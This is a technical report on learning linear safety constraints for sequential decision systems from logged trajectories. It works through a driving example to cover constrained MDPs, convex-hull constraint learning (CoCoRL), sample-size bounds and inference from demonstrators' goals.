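# Learning Linear Safety Constraints from Logged Trajectories: Distribution Shift, Coverage and Confounding

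## What is a linear safety constraint, and what can a log say about it?

A safety constraint is a limit on the behaviour of a system that makes a series of decisions, such as a self-driving car or a program that recommends drug doses. Engineers can write the limit by hand, or a program can learn it from a log, which is a record of how people or machines have operated the system. A linear safety constraint requires a weighted sum of measured features of behaviour not to exceed a threshold. Learning the constraint means finding the weights and the threshold.

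One reason to learn the rule is that competent people often cannot state it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed what a highway driver trades off, such as following distance and the frequency of lane changes, and said that they could drive but could not confidently assign a weight to each item. The right limit may also vary with circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a highway merge, where a short gap is acceptable in slow, dense traffic but not at speed in bad weather. Finding such limits by trial and error on a real road or with a real patient causes the accidents that the constraint is meant to prevent.

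### From trips to feature expectations

A log records trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one car trip or one hospital stay. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) writes the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the first state multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the next state follows. Changing the policy, for example by changing the driver, changes only the action probabilities in this product. The logging policy is the human or automatic policy whose behaviour the log records. The new policy is the one that engineers will train or run under the learned constraint.

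The usual model for safe behaviour is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A CMDP has states, actions, transition probabilities between states, a distribution of starting states, a reward to maximise and one or more costs, each with a threshold. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. A policy π satisfies the constraint if its expected total discounted cost, J(π), is at most the threshold b.

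Now suppose that the cost of a single step is a weighted sum of features, c(s, a) = w · f(s, a), where f lists the measurements in state s under action a, and w lists the weights. Then

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w · f(sₜ, aₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)] = w · f(π).

The weights don't depend on time or chance, so we can move them outside the sum and the average. This leaves f(π), the vector of feature expectations, which contains the expected discounted sum of each feature when the system follows π. Abbeel and Ng derived this identity for rewards, and *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for costs. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected cost, even if they drive differently. In a space with one axis per feature, the constraint's boundary is flat and given by w · f(π) = b.

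Abbeel and Ng mix two policies by tossing a coin before each trip to decide which one drives the whole way. The identity implies that the mixture's feature expectations lie on the straight line between those of the two policies, so if both policies satisfy the constraint, every mixture of them does too. The safe set, which is all behaviour that satisfies the constraints, is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points. Lindner and colleagues build a learning method on convexity alone.

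In this report's running example, each driver is a policy described by two features, speed excess u and closeness to the car ahead v. Both are between 0 and 1 and are averaged over the driver's trips. (Multiplying a discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into such an average.) The true rule, which the learner does not know, is u + v ≤ 1, so both weights and the threshold are 1. A fast driver who keeps well back, at (0.8, 0.1), is safe, and so is a slow driver who follows closely, at (0.2, 0.7). A driver at (0.7, 0.6) is unsafe because u + v is 1.3.

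### A limit on every state or on the total

The rule as just stated limits an average, so a driver can satisfy it while exceeding the limit for part of a trip. For example, a driver who spends half of each trip at (0.9, 0.7) and the other half at (0.1, 0.1) averages (0.5, 0.4). These sum to 0.9, so the driver passes. If the rule required u + v ≤ 1 at every moment, the same driver would violate it for half of each trip.

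Limits on a total and limits at every step suit different problems. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a limit on a total with an electric car, which must use less energy before the next charging station than its battery holds. No single moment of heavy energy use matters, but a single collision does. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish seven common forms of constraint, including a limit on the expected total and a strict version that keeps the cost below its threshold at every step with probability 1. Liu and colleagues point out that a limit on the expected total allows even states with very high cost, as long as the policy seldom reaches them.

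The two are related. If costs are never negative, limiting the expected total to zero means the cost must be zero at every step that has any chance of happening. Wachi and colleagues also cite the result that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. For example, if a policy averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per trip, the chance that a trip contains any is at most 1%.

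A limit on a total can enforce w · f(s, a) ≤ b at every step only if the total counts just the excess over b, so that steps below b don't offset steps above it. This excess is zero until w · f(s, a) reaches b and then increases, so it is not a weighted sum of the original features, and it can't be computed as a new feature without already knowing w and b. A method that learns a limit on averages has therefore not learned a limit on states, even when both have the same weights.

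### What different logs reveal

The simplest kind of log contains only unlabelled trips by drivers whom we trust to have obeyed the rule, so it has no examples of forbidden behaviour. Suppose the log holds the drivers at (0.8, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.1). These points are consistent with the true rule, but also with u + v ≤ 0.9, with the pair of limits u ≤ 0.8 and v ≤ 0.7, and with no rule at all. To choose between these possibilities, the learner has to assume something about why the drivers chose these values. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) assume that the demonstrators pursued a known reward as well as the constraint allowed. Under that assumption, a driver who wants to go faster but doesn't is evidence of a limit.

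Other logs record violations. The records come in several grains, which *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) separates:

- a cost for every step, which the CMDP supplies by definition and benchmarks attach to every transition;
- one label per trajectory, safe or unsafe, depending on whether its total cost exceeded the budget;
- a preference between two segments of behaviour, which gives an order but no magnitude.

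Any of these gives the learner evidence from the forbidden side. If a driver at (0.5, 0.4) is safe and one at (0.7, 0.6) is unsafe, the boundary passes between them, but its direction is still unknown because both u ≤ 0.6 and u + v ≤ 1 separate the two points. Coarser labels leave more undetermined. Labeling a whole trip unsafe does not show which minute was unsafe, and a preference between two trips does not establish that either was safe.

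Even when a log records costs, a method's results can still depend on the mix of trajectories in it. *COptiDICE* (2022) describes tests in small random CMDPs with logs from two policies, one that stayed within the cost limit and one that exceeded it. The baseline methods partly reproduced the behaviour in the log, so they committed fewer violations when 80% of the trajectories came from the policy within the limit than when most came from the other policy.

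A third possibility is a log of expert behaviour plus a second dataset from poorer or careless policies, with no violation labels. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, ICSDICE, that uses both datasets to find behaviour that would have earned more reward than the experts' but that the experts avoided. If novices often drive at (0.7, 0.6) and arrive sooner, but no expert ever does so, a prohibition is a natural explanation.

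But perhaps the experts simply dislike tailgating. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. This is why inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which infers constraints from behaviour that pursues a reward while obeying them, usually takes the reward as known. The learner also needs to know which trips are the experts'. Someone must also produce the careless trips, a requirement that Zhang and colleagues consider a serious drawback in real systems.

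### Three faults that a log can have

Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the log and those that will occur under the new policy. In the example, the log comes from commuters with u between 0.2 and 0.3, for whom "v at most 0.75" is nearly the right rule. The new policy drives at u = 0.8 and v = 0.7, which that rule permits even though u + v is 1.5.

Coverage is how well the log represents the states and actions that matter for the constraint. It is poor if every logged driver keeps v at 0.2, because the log then contains no evidence about how closeness affects safety.

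A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the logged action and the logged outcome. For example, drivers keep more distance in fog but also crash more. If the log omits fog, keeping more distance will be associated with a high crash rate in the data.

Shift and coverage both concern where the data lie, but shift also depends on which new policy is being considered. Theorists often measure the mismatch between policy and data as a ratio. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) divides how often the best policy visits each state and action by how often the data contain it, and assumes that the largest such ratio has a known bound. If the ratio is infinite, improvement is impossible without further assumptions, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Linearity is one such assumption. Under it, the log need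 not contain every state if its features vary in every direction. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, contrasts data that spread over all dimensions with data that gather around a line and leave the perpendicular direction empty.

### Why a longer log may not help

More trips do reduce random error. Abbeel and Ng estimate feature expectations by averaging over m observed trajectories, and show that with k features it suffices to have

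m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

for their algorithm to match the expert's performance to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states does not enter the formula. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many trips, which is expensive but possible.

If the log in which v is always 0.2 also recorded violations, they would begin as u passes 0.8. A rule of the form w₁u + w₂v ≤ 1 would then fit perfectly whenever 0.8w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 1. The true weights (1, 1) satisfy this equation, but so do (1.25, 0) and (0.75, 2). For a new driver with v = 0.6, the true rule permits u up to 0.4, the weights (1.25, 0) permit u up to 0.8, and the weights (0.75, 2) permit no speed at all. Data from a million more drivers at v = 0.2 would locate the 0.8 threshold more precisely but would not help choose between these weights.

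The commuters' data is slightly more useful because their u varies, though only between 0.2 and 0.3. We could estimate the boundary's slope in that range from a huge log with recorded violations. Extending that slope to u = 0.8 is safe only if the boundary stays straight all the way, which we can't confirm with more data from the same range.

Confounding is worse still, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) distinguishes the distribution of outcomes among records where somebody chose an action from the distribution that would follow if a policy imposed that action. The constraint depends on the second distribution, but the log contains samples from the first. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) gives a decision problem with one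 state and two actions in which a hidden confounder biases the result "even in the limit of infinite data". The underlying difficulty, as *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) illustrates, is that two different worlds can generate the same distribution of observations, so a longer log mostly narrows the error bars around the wrong value.

### Why assume linearity?

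Restricting the learner to weighted sums leaves it only one weight per feature and one threshold per constraint to fit, so a modest log can be enough. People can also read the result. An engineer who sees a negative weight on closeness to the car ahead will suspect a fault in the data or an effect of fog. The optimisation is also tractable, because the expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action. In small problems, one can find the best policy under the constraint by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear limits. Lindner and colleagues solve their grid-world experiments this way.

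In a finite problem, the linearity assumption rules out no cost function because, as Lindner and colleagues remark, the occupancy measure can itself serve as the feature vector. But this can require far more features. One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems is a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, which they describe with 64 features, one per block of cells. Using a separate feature for each cell and action would take 65,536. By the formula above, we would then need more than a thousand times as many trips, and the log would provide no evidence about the cost of any cell-action pair it doesn't contain.

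So in practice someone chooses a short list of features, and the guarantees are conditional on that choice. If the true cost of a step differs from the weighted sum of these features by at most η, the expected discounted total is off by at most η/(1 − γ), or by η on the averaged scale of the example. Abbeel and Ng report a similarly gradual decline when rewards are only approximately linear. But η is the largest error over all states the new policy may visit, and the log can be used to check the error only in states the logging policy visited.

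A missing feature can make η large. The erratic driver from before has averages (0.5, 0.4), and so does a steady driver who holds those two values throughout. Speeding and tailgating at the same moment is presumably worse than doing each separately, but no choice of weights on u and v can distinguish these two drivers. Adding a feature for the product of speed excess and closeness, averaged over the trip, separates them, because it is 0.32 for the erratic driver and 0.20 for the steady one. The constraint stays linear in its weights, so the mathematics doesn't change. But someone has to think of the product, and the log has to contain the moment-by-moment values needed to compute it. If the log never recorded the missing feature, as might happen with fog, it can't be added this way, and if drivers reacted to it, it is also a hidden confounder.

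## What can be concluded from safe trajectories alone?

A log of only safe trajectories is consistent with many constraints, but we can still infer from it that some new behaviour is safe. If the constraint is linear, any mixture of safe policies is also safe, whatever the weights and threshold are. Lindner and colleagues build on this property in Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL).

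The demonstrators, meaning the people or programs whose trips are in the log, may pursue different rewards. CoCoRL can learn the constraints without being given these rewards or a model of how the environment responds to actions. It does assume that all demonstrators obey the same constraints, and that these are linear in the expected totals of features that the log records.

### From demonstrators to constraints

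CoCoRL has four steps:

1. For each demonstrator, average the discounted feature sums over that person's trips. The result is an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations, which is one point in feature space.
2. Take the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. With two features, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.
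3. Write each flat face of the hull as a linear constraint.
4. Solve the CMDP with these constraints and the reward of the new task.

Suppose the log contains three drivers, at (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), who all satisfy the true rule, u + v ≤ 1. Their hull is a triangle. The weights for its sloping edge must give the same sum at both ends, so 0.6w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂, which means w₁ = w₂. If we set both to 1, the sum is 0.8 along the edge and 0.4 at (0.2, 0.2), so the permitted side is u + v ≤ 0.8. The other two edges give u ≥ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.2, or −u ≤ −0.2 and −v ≤ −0.2 in standard form.

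The new policy doesn't have to copy anybody. It can drive in any way that keeps its averages inside the triangle, for instance at (0.4, 0.3), where none of the three drivers is. But the fourth step requires a simulator or a model of the environment, because the optimiser has to predict the feature expectations of policies that nobody has run. (Estimating them from old logs brings problems of its own.)

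The triangle also makes the geometry look easier than it usually is. With d features, a hull has an interior only if there are at least d + 1 demonstrators. The grid with 64 features in Abbeel and Ng would need 65. With fewer, the hull is flat, and the new policy has to satisfy some of the constraints as exact equalities. The number of faces can also grow very quickly with the number of demonstrators when there are many features. In that case it is easier to skip the third step. A policy π lies in the hull of demonstrators π₁, …, πₖ exactly when there are numbers λ₁, …, λₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

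f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ).

In a small CMDP, a linear program can search for the policy and these numbers together.

### Why the hull is safe and nothing larger is

The proof of safety takes one line. Let w · f ≤ b be any one of the true constraints. For a policy in the hull,

w · f(π) = λ₁ w · f(π₁) + … + λₖ w · f(πₖ) ≤ λ₁b + … + λₖb = b.

The policy's cost is a weighted average of the demonstrators' costs, so if each of those is at most b, the policy's cost is too. For the policy at (0.4, 0.3), the weights λ are 0.25 for the driver at (0.2, 0.2), 0.5 for the one at (0.6, 0.2) and 0.25 for the one at (0.2, 0.6). Its coordinates sum to 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7. The argument applies to every true constraint at once, even if we don't know how many there are. It also doesn't require the demonstrators to be good at their tasks, so a safe driver who wastes half an hour on each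 trip is as useful as a safe driver who is quick.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee. Because the hull is convex, any point outside it can be separated from the whole hull by a flat boundary. If that boundary were the true constraint, all the demonstrators would be safe and the log would be exactly the same, but a policy at the outside point would be unsafe. The log alone is therefore not enough to certify that point as safe.

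Assuming that the demonstrators are skilled doesn't help if their rewards are unknown, because a driver with no preference between policies behaves optimally whatever he does. The assumption can help only if the log comes with some information about what the drivers wanted.

To keep this guarantee, CoCoRL has to reject some safe policies. In the example, a policy at (0.5, 0.45) is safe, since its sum is 0.95, but CoCoRL rejects it because the three drivers are also consistent with a limit of 0.8 or 0.9. If every combination of u and v is achievable, the true safe set is a triangle with an area of 0.5. The hull has an area of 0.08, or 16% of the safe set.

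By the same reasoning, CoCoRL also rejects a policy at (0.1, 0.1), even though it is slower and keeps further back than any driver in the log. The log doesn't rule out a minimum speed, and a motorway may well have one. But the learned constraint "u ≥ 0.2" means only that nobody in the log drove more slowly, not that CoCoRL has discovered a traffic rule.

### Assuming that less is never worse

An engineer often knows the sign of a weight but not its size. Syed and Schapire use this kind of knowledge about rewards in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They assume that increasing a feature never lowers the reward, and look for a policy that does well relative to the expert under the least favourable weights. A policy that beats the expert on every feature earns more than the expert whatever the weights are, so their algorithm can improve on the expert without learning the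 reward.

The same idea enlarges the region that the hull certifies as safe. If no true weight is negative, lowering speed excess or closeness can't raise the cost, so a policy is safe if some point in the hull has at least as much of both features. In the example, the certified region becomes u ≤ 0.6, v ≤ 0.6 and u + v ≤ 0.8. It includes (0.1, 0.1), and its area is 0.28, which is 56% of the true safe set, compared with 16% for the hull alone.

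It still excludes (0.5, 0.45), since limits of 0.8 or 0.9 on the sum remain possible. It also excludes the safe point (0.7, 0.1), because nobody in the log drove at a speed excess above 0.6, so the true rule might be u ≤ 0.6.

The assumption need not cover every feature. Syed and Schapire point out that adding the negative of each feature to the list lets non-negative weights express any sign, though it roughly doubles the number of features. If we do this for both u and v, a policy has to match some point in the hull in both features, so the region is the plain hull again. If we do it only for speed, the region keeps the lower limit u ≥ 0.2 but drops the one on v. That would be sensible on a road where driving very slowly is dangerous and extra distance isn't.

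### When the hull approaches the true safe set

More demonstrators can enlarge the hull but never shrink it. Whether it grows to fill the safe set depends on how they behave, and for this Lindner and colleagues do need them to be skilled. Their convergence theorems concern regret, which here means the reward the new policy loses on its task by staying in the hull instead of the true safe set.

The simpler theorem assumes that the true safe set has finitely many corners and that every reward is linear in the features, so some corner is always a best policy. It also assumes that each demonstrator is at the best corner for their own reward, and that the demonstrators' rewards and the new task's reward are drawn independently from the same distribution. Then, for any δ > 0, the probability of nonzero regret is at most δ if there are enough demonstrators.

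Let pᵢ be the probability that a randomly drawn reward makes corner i the best. Corner i is best for the new task with probability pᵢ, and all k demonstrators missed it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The probability that the new task's best corner is unvisited is therefore the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all corners. Each term is at most 1/(ek), where e is about 2.718, so with N corners the total is at most N/(ek).

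The true safe set in the example has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). By this bound, 23 demonstrators are enough to keep the chance of regret to 5%. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features. If each of 20 features had its own lower and upper limit, the safe set would have 2²⁰ corners, and the same bound would require about 7.7 million demonstrators.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the hull fills the whole safe set. The hull leaves out any corner that no demonstrator wants, which does no harm as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. If all the drivers are commuters and the new task is an ambulance run, the assumption that old and new tasks share a distribution fails. The policy will still be safe, but it may be far slower than necessary.

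A second theorem allows for imperfect demonstrators. It assumes that the probability of a safe policy increases exponentially with its reward, so demonstrators favour better policies but sometimes choose worse ones. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the regret again reaches zero with high probability after enough demonstrations, but one lemma in the proof treats a probability density as a probability. When feature expectations can vary continuously, such a demonstrator has zero probability of landing exactly on a corner, however high the density is there. The assumption still implies that the regret shrinks towards zero, generally without reaching it, because every small neighbourhood of a corner has positive probability and the hull therefore gets closer and closer to the corner.

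Both results require the demonstrators to go right up to the limit, which none of the three drivers in the example does. If every driver habitually leaves a margin of 0.2, the hull will stop at 0.8, even with a million drivers.

### How many trips per driver?

So far the demonstrators' feature expectations have been exact. In practice they are averages over a limited number of trips, and a driver who happened to have a few fast trips will appear further out than he belongs. Lindner and colleagues give a bound on the number m of trips that each demonstrator must supply. With d features between 0 and 1, n true constraints and k demonstrators, they state that

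m > d · log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

is enough for every policy in the estimated hull to exceed each threshold by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the example, let d = 2, n = 1, k = 3, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The logarithm of 60 is 4.094, so the formula gives 2 × 4.094 / (2 × 0.01 × 0.1), or about 4,100 trips per driver.

The proof in the appendix doesn't support this formula, because both d and (1 − γ) should be squared. It relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the error of an average in terms of how much any single observation can change it. If every weight is between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of one trip lies between 0 and d/(1 − γ), so replacing one trip out of m changes the average cost by at most c = d/(m(1 − γ)). The inequality then says that the error exceeds ε with probability at most

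exp(−2ε²/(mc²)) = exp(−2ε²m(1 − γ)²/d²).

The appendix uses the range d/(1 − γ) in the exponent without squaring it. If we square it and allow for nk possible errors, one for each constraint and demonstrator, we get

m > d² · log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

This gives about 81,900 trips per driver, 20 times as many. The published formula also has inconsistent units. Both ε and d/(1 − γ) are amounts of discounted cost, so the number of trips should depend only on their ratio, but in the published formula it does not. The corresponding bounds in Abbeel and Ng and in Syed and Schapire both contain (1 − γ)².

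The correction does not change the method, and the larger number is partly due to a strict accuracy requirement. The formula measures ε on the discounted total, where the example's threshold is 10 instead of 1, so the required accuracy is 1%. If an error of 0.1 on the averaged scale is acceptable, ε becomes 1 on the discounted total and 819 trips per driver are enough. The d² factor comes from allowing every weight to be as large as 1. It disappears if the weights add up to at most 1, as in the setting of Syed and Schapire.

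A trajectory must also be long enough for its discounted feature sums to approximate the infinite sums. When γ is 0.9, 47 recorded steps are enough to keep the truncation error within 0.1 per feature, according to a formula in Syed and Schapire.

### One trip per driver

Many real logs have thousands of drivers and one trip from each. We could treat each trip as a separate demonstrator, but the guarantee would then rule nothing out, because with m = 1 and the other values as before, the corrected bound allows an error of 2.9 on the averaged scale, and u + v can never exceed 2.

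The error also biases the hull outward. A driver who averages (0.6, 0.2) over a year may have had one bad morning at (0.9, 0.5). If that is the trip in the log, the point lies outside the true safe set and extends the hull past the boundary. A calm morning at (0.3, 0.1) doesn't pull the hull back, because a hull depends only on its outermost points. With more drivers, the log collects more bad mornings and the hull keeps growing past the boundary, whereas the error in an average would tend to shrink.

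One solution is to pool drivers into groups and use each group's average as a point. If every driver in a group is safe, the group's expected average is also safe, by the same argument as for the hull. McDiarmid's inequality doesn't require the trips to come from the same driver, so three groups of 819 drivers with one trip each give the same guarantee as three drivers with 819 trips each.

But if the groups are random, their averages will all be nearly the same, and the hull will shrink almost to a point. The analyst has to form the groups in advance from something in the log other than u and v, such as city or vehicle type, and hope that driving styles differ between them. Sorting the trips by their measured u and v would put the bad mornings in the fastest group.

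A single trip per driver is enough in one case, when the record shows that each trip, and not just the driver's average, stayed within the limit. Every point then satisfies the constraint exactly, with no sampling error. For example, an electric car that reached the charging station did not use more energy than its battery held. A new policy in the hull of such trips is safe in the usual sense that its expected use is within the limit, but it may not reach the station every time.

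### Tests in grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL with 100 random seeds in 10-by-10 gridworlds, where an agent moves between cells to collect reward and the constraints limit how often it may visit some of them. They then used a driving simulation, where the agent controls a car at an intersection with other traffic. In both, they applied the learned constraints to the same task, to a new task, and in a changed environment.

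The baselines for CoCoRL were three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. The first learned a separate reward for each demonstrator and averaged them, in the hope that the individual goals would cancel out and leave the shared constraints as a penalty. The second learned a shared penalty alongside the individual rewards. The third was given the true rewards, which CoCoRL is not given, and learned only the penalty.

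CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings, and with about 200 demonstrations at the intersection they also earned good rewards. Policies from reward learning often violated the constraints. At the intersection they mostly avoided crashes, which the reward also penalized, but they violated constraints that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit and the minimum distance to other cars. Lindner and colleagues also prove that reward learning can be unsafe in this way.

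An exact copy of a safe driver has the same feature expectations, so it is just as safe, but imitation doesn't take the reward of a new task into account. Syed and Schapire observe that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which matches an expert's feature expectations, guarantees a result neither much better nor much worse than the expert's. CoCoRL uses the demonstrations only to constrain the new policy, and uses the new reward to choose a policy within those constraints.

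The success in changed environments is expected, because the proof doesn't depend on the effects of actions. If every point in the hull satisfies u + v ≤ 1, a policy satisfies it on any road as long as its averages, computed for that road, lie in the hull. But the proof requires the rule to stay the same. If ice lowers the safe limit from 1 to 0.7, constraints learned in summer will still permit a sum of 0.8, and CoCoRL cannot detect the problem.

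A changed environment can also leave the agent with no policy inside the hull. If traffic is so dense that every car has a closeness above 0.6, the agent can't achieve any of the three drivers' averages or any mixture of them. When the optimiser found no policy that satisfied the learned constraints, the experimenters had the agent stand still. This is reasonable in a grid, but the log provides no evidence that it is safe, since a stationary car on an empty road is at (0, 0), which is outside the triangle. The engineers have to rely on their own knowledge that standing still is safe, and on a motorway it wouldn't be. The fallback also means that a low count of violations partly reflects how often the agent did nothing, so one has to read the violations together with the rewards.

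All the demonstrations were synthetic. In the intersection tests, a program optimised driving controllers for different rewards under the true constraints and recorded the result. The controllers were therefore safe and chosen to earn high reward, and the constraints used exactly the features that the learner received. The theorems require these conditions. The tests show that the method works when the conditions hold, even with an approximate optimiser, but they do not show whether it works with human drivers, who may not meet any of the conditions.

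### One unsafe driver

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that CoCoRL relies on safe demonstrators. To see how much, suppose the log wrongly includes the unsafe driver at (0.7, 0.6), whose coordinates sum to 1.3, as a fourth safe driver.

The hull is now a four-sided figure with the constraints u ≥ 0.2, v ≥ 0.2, v ≤ 0.6 and 4u − v ≤ 2.2. It no longer includes the limit on u + v. One fifth of the permitted area is unsafe. The practical risk is higher than that because the optimiser doesn't pick a point at random. If the new task rewards both speed and closeness, the optimiser will choose (0.7, 0.6), the worst point in the region.

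Adding more safe drivers doesn't help. A thousand of them would outweigh the unsafe one in an average, but he would remain a corner of the hull. Assuming that less of a feature is never worse doesn't help either, because it also permits every policy with less of both features than his, such as one at (0.65, 0.5).

If no demonstrator exceeds the threshold by more than some amount, then no policy in the hull does either, because a weighted average of the excesses can't be larger than the largest one, which is 0.3 here. Pooling demonstrators also reduces the error. The average of the four drivers is (0.425, 0.4), which is safe, although a hull built from such averages is smaller.

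Discarding the most extreme drivers as a precaution can remove safe ones. The driver at (0.8, 0.1) is extreme but safe, and he is the only evidence in the log that such speeds are acceptable. His position alone doesn't distinguish him from a driver who breaks the rule, so someone has to check whether he is safe by other means. With few features this can be quick, because only the drivers at the corners of the hull need checking. If they are safe, the proof covers everyone inside. With many features, most of the drivers in the log are likely to be at corners, so most would need checking.

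## How does assuming a goal help to locate the boundary?

A hull of safe trips ends at the outermost trips in the log. If we know what the drivers wanted, we may be able to explain why nobody went further. If a driver passed up an available option that would have served his goal better, that option probably broke a rule.

Suppose that a driver in a hurry would ideally have a speed excess of 0.7 and a closeness of 0.5, and that his dissatisfaction with any other style is

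D(u, v) = (u − 0.7)² + (v − 0.5)².

His ideal sums to 1.2, so the true rule, u + v ≤ 1, forbids it. The best permitted point is (0.6, 0.4). Suppose a learner is given D and his choice of (0.6, 0.4), but not the rule. The points he would have preferred all lie inside the circle that is centered on his ideal and passes through (0.6, 0.4). If they were all otherwise available to him, the rule must forbid them all. The only straight boundary that permits (0.6, 0.4) and excludes the whole inside of the circle is the tangent at that point, u + v = 1. So if the rule is a single linear constraint, one driver with a known goal is enough to find it, whereas the hull of the same log would be a single point.

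### When the learner assumes the wrong goal

Another driver wants a comfortable trip. His ideal, (0.4, 0.2), is well within the rule, so he drives that way. If the learner assumes he is in the same hurry as the first driver, it will infer that something kept him from (0.7, 0.5), and the tangent will give u + v ≤ 0.6. This rule is false, but it errs towards caution.

A wrong goal can also produce a dangerous rule. Suppose the learner sees the hurried driver at (0.6, 0.4) and assumes he wanted to go faster but was content with his following distance, so his ideal was (1, 0.4). The tangent is then u = 0.6, and the rule u ≤ 0.6 permits a driver at (0.6, 0.9), whose sum is 1.5. CoCoRL can't make this mistake because it doesn't use the drivers' goals.

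The better course must also have been physically possible. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) counts both legal and physical limits as constraints, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine that can't accelerate faster than 4 m/s². That is reasonable for predicting what a car will do. But a limit inferred this way may come from a weak engine, in which case it has nothing to do with safety and won't apply to a car with a stronger one.

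### Generating the trips that nobody took

A real trip has many states, so we can't simply draw a circle around the better alternatives. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate them by computer. Their constraint applies to every state, so a trajectory is unsafe if any one of its states is. The learner has to know the demonstrator's goal, the effects of actions and the limits of the controls. (They express the goal as a cost to minimise, such as path length. This is a reward with its sign reversed, and is separate from the safety cost in a CMDP.)

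The method has three steps:

1. For each demonstration, sample trajectories that have the same start and end, are physically possible and serve the goal better. The sampler starts from one such trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction without leaving the set, and repeats.
2. Divide the space into cells, each with an unknown value of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.
3. Solve for these values, requiring that the cells on every demonstration sum to 0 and that the cells on every better trajectory sum to at least 1.

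The third step is an integer program, meaning an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers.

Chou and colleagues tried the idea on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, where the demonstrators took the shortest safe path. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. The table gives the number that remain.

| Demonstrations | Using safe paths only | Also using shorter paths that nobody took |
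|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited, which accounts for the 256 possibilities. We can tell from the shorter paths whether six of them are safe. At least one of the other two is unsafe, but we can't tell which, because no shorter path crosses only one of them.

A better trajectory that differs from the demonstration in many places is weak evidence, because any of the changed states could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore also alter short stretches of the demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If only one state has changed, that state must be unsafe.

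The method can only prove that states near the edge of the unsafe region are unsafe. A trajectory that moves in small steps has to cross the edge before it reaches the middle, so an unsafe edge is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided that trajectory. If demonstrators want the shortest path, a straight demonstration does not reveal any unsafe states, because no shorter path exists.

People are also imperfect optimisers, so a path that costs slightly less than theirs may still be safe. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90% of the driver's. As the cost rose from 90% to 100% of the driver's, the assumed probability that the path was unsafe fell from 1 to 0. This test had the largest error of their experiments.

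### From cells to a polytope

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten cells per axis, six features need a million cells. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the grid with a polytope, a region with flat faces, and solves for the weights and threshold of each face.

Suppose the unsafe region consists of the states x that satisfy hⱼ · x ≤ gⱼ for every face j. A state is outside the region if it breaks at least one of these inequalities. So for each demonstrated state, the program has to choose a face that the state lies beyond, and for each better trajectory, it has to choose a state that lies inside. These are yes-or-no choices, whereas the weights and thresholds can be any numbers, which makes this a mixed-integer program. A choice z, equal to 0 or 1, enters an inequality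 with the help of a very large number M:

hⱼ · x ≤ gⱼ + M(1 − z).

If z is 1, the inequality must hold. If z is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the inequality has no effect.

More than one polytope may fit the data, but we can still test a particular state by requiring it to be safe and solving again. If there is no solution, the state is unsafe in every polytope that fits. Requiring it to be unsafe instead tests whether it is safe in every polytope that fits. If both versions have solutions, we can't tell from the data whether the state is safe.

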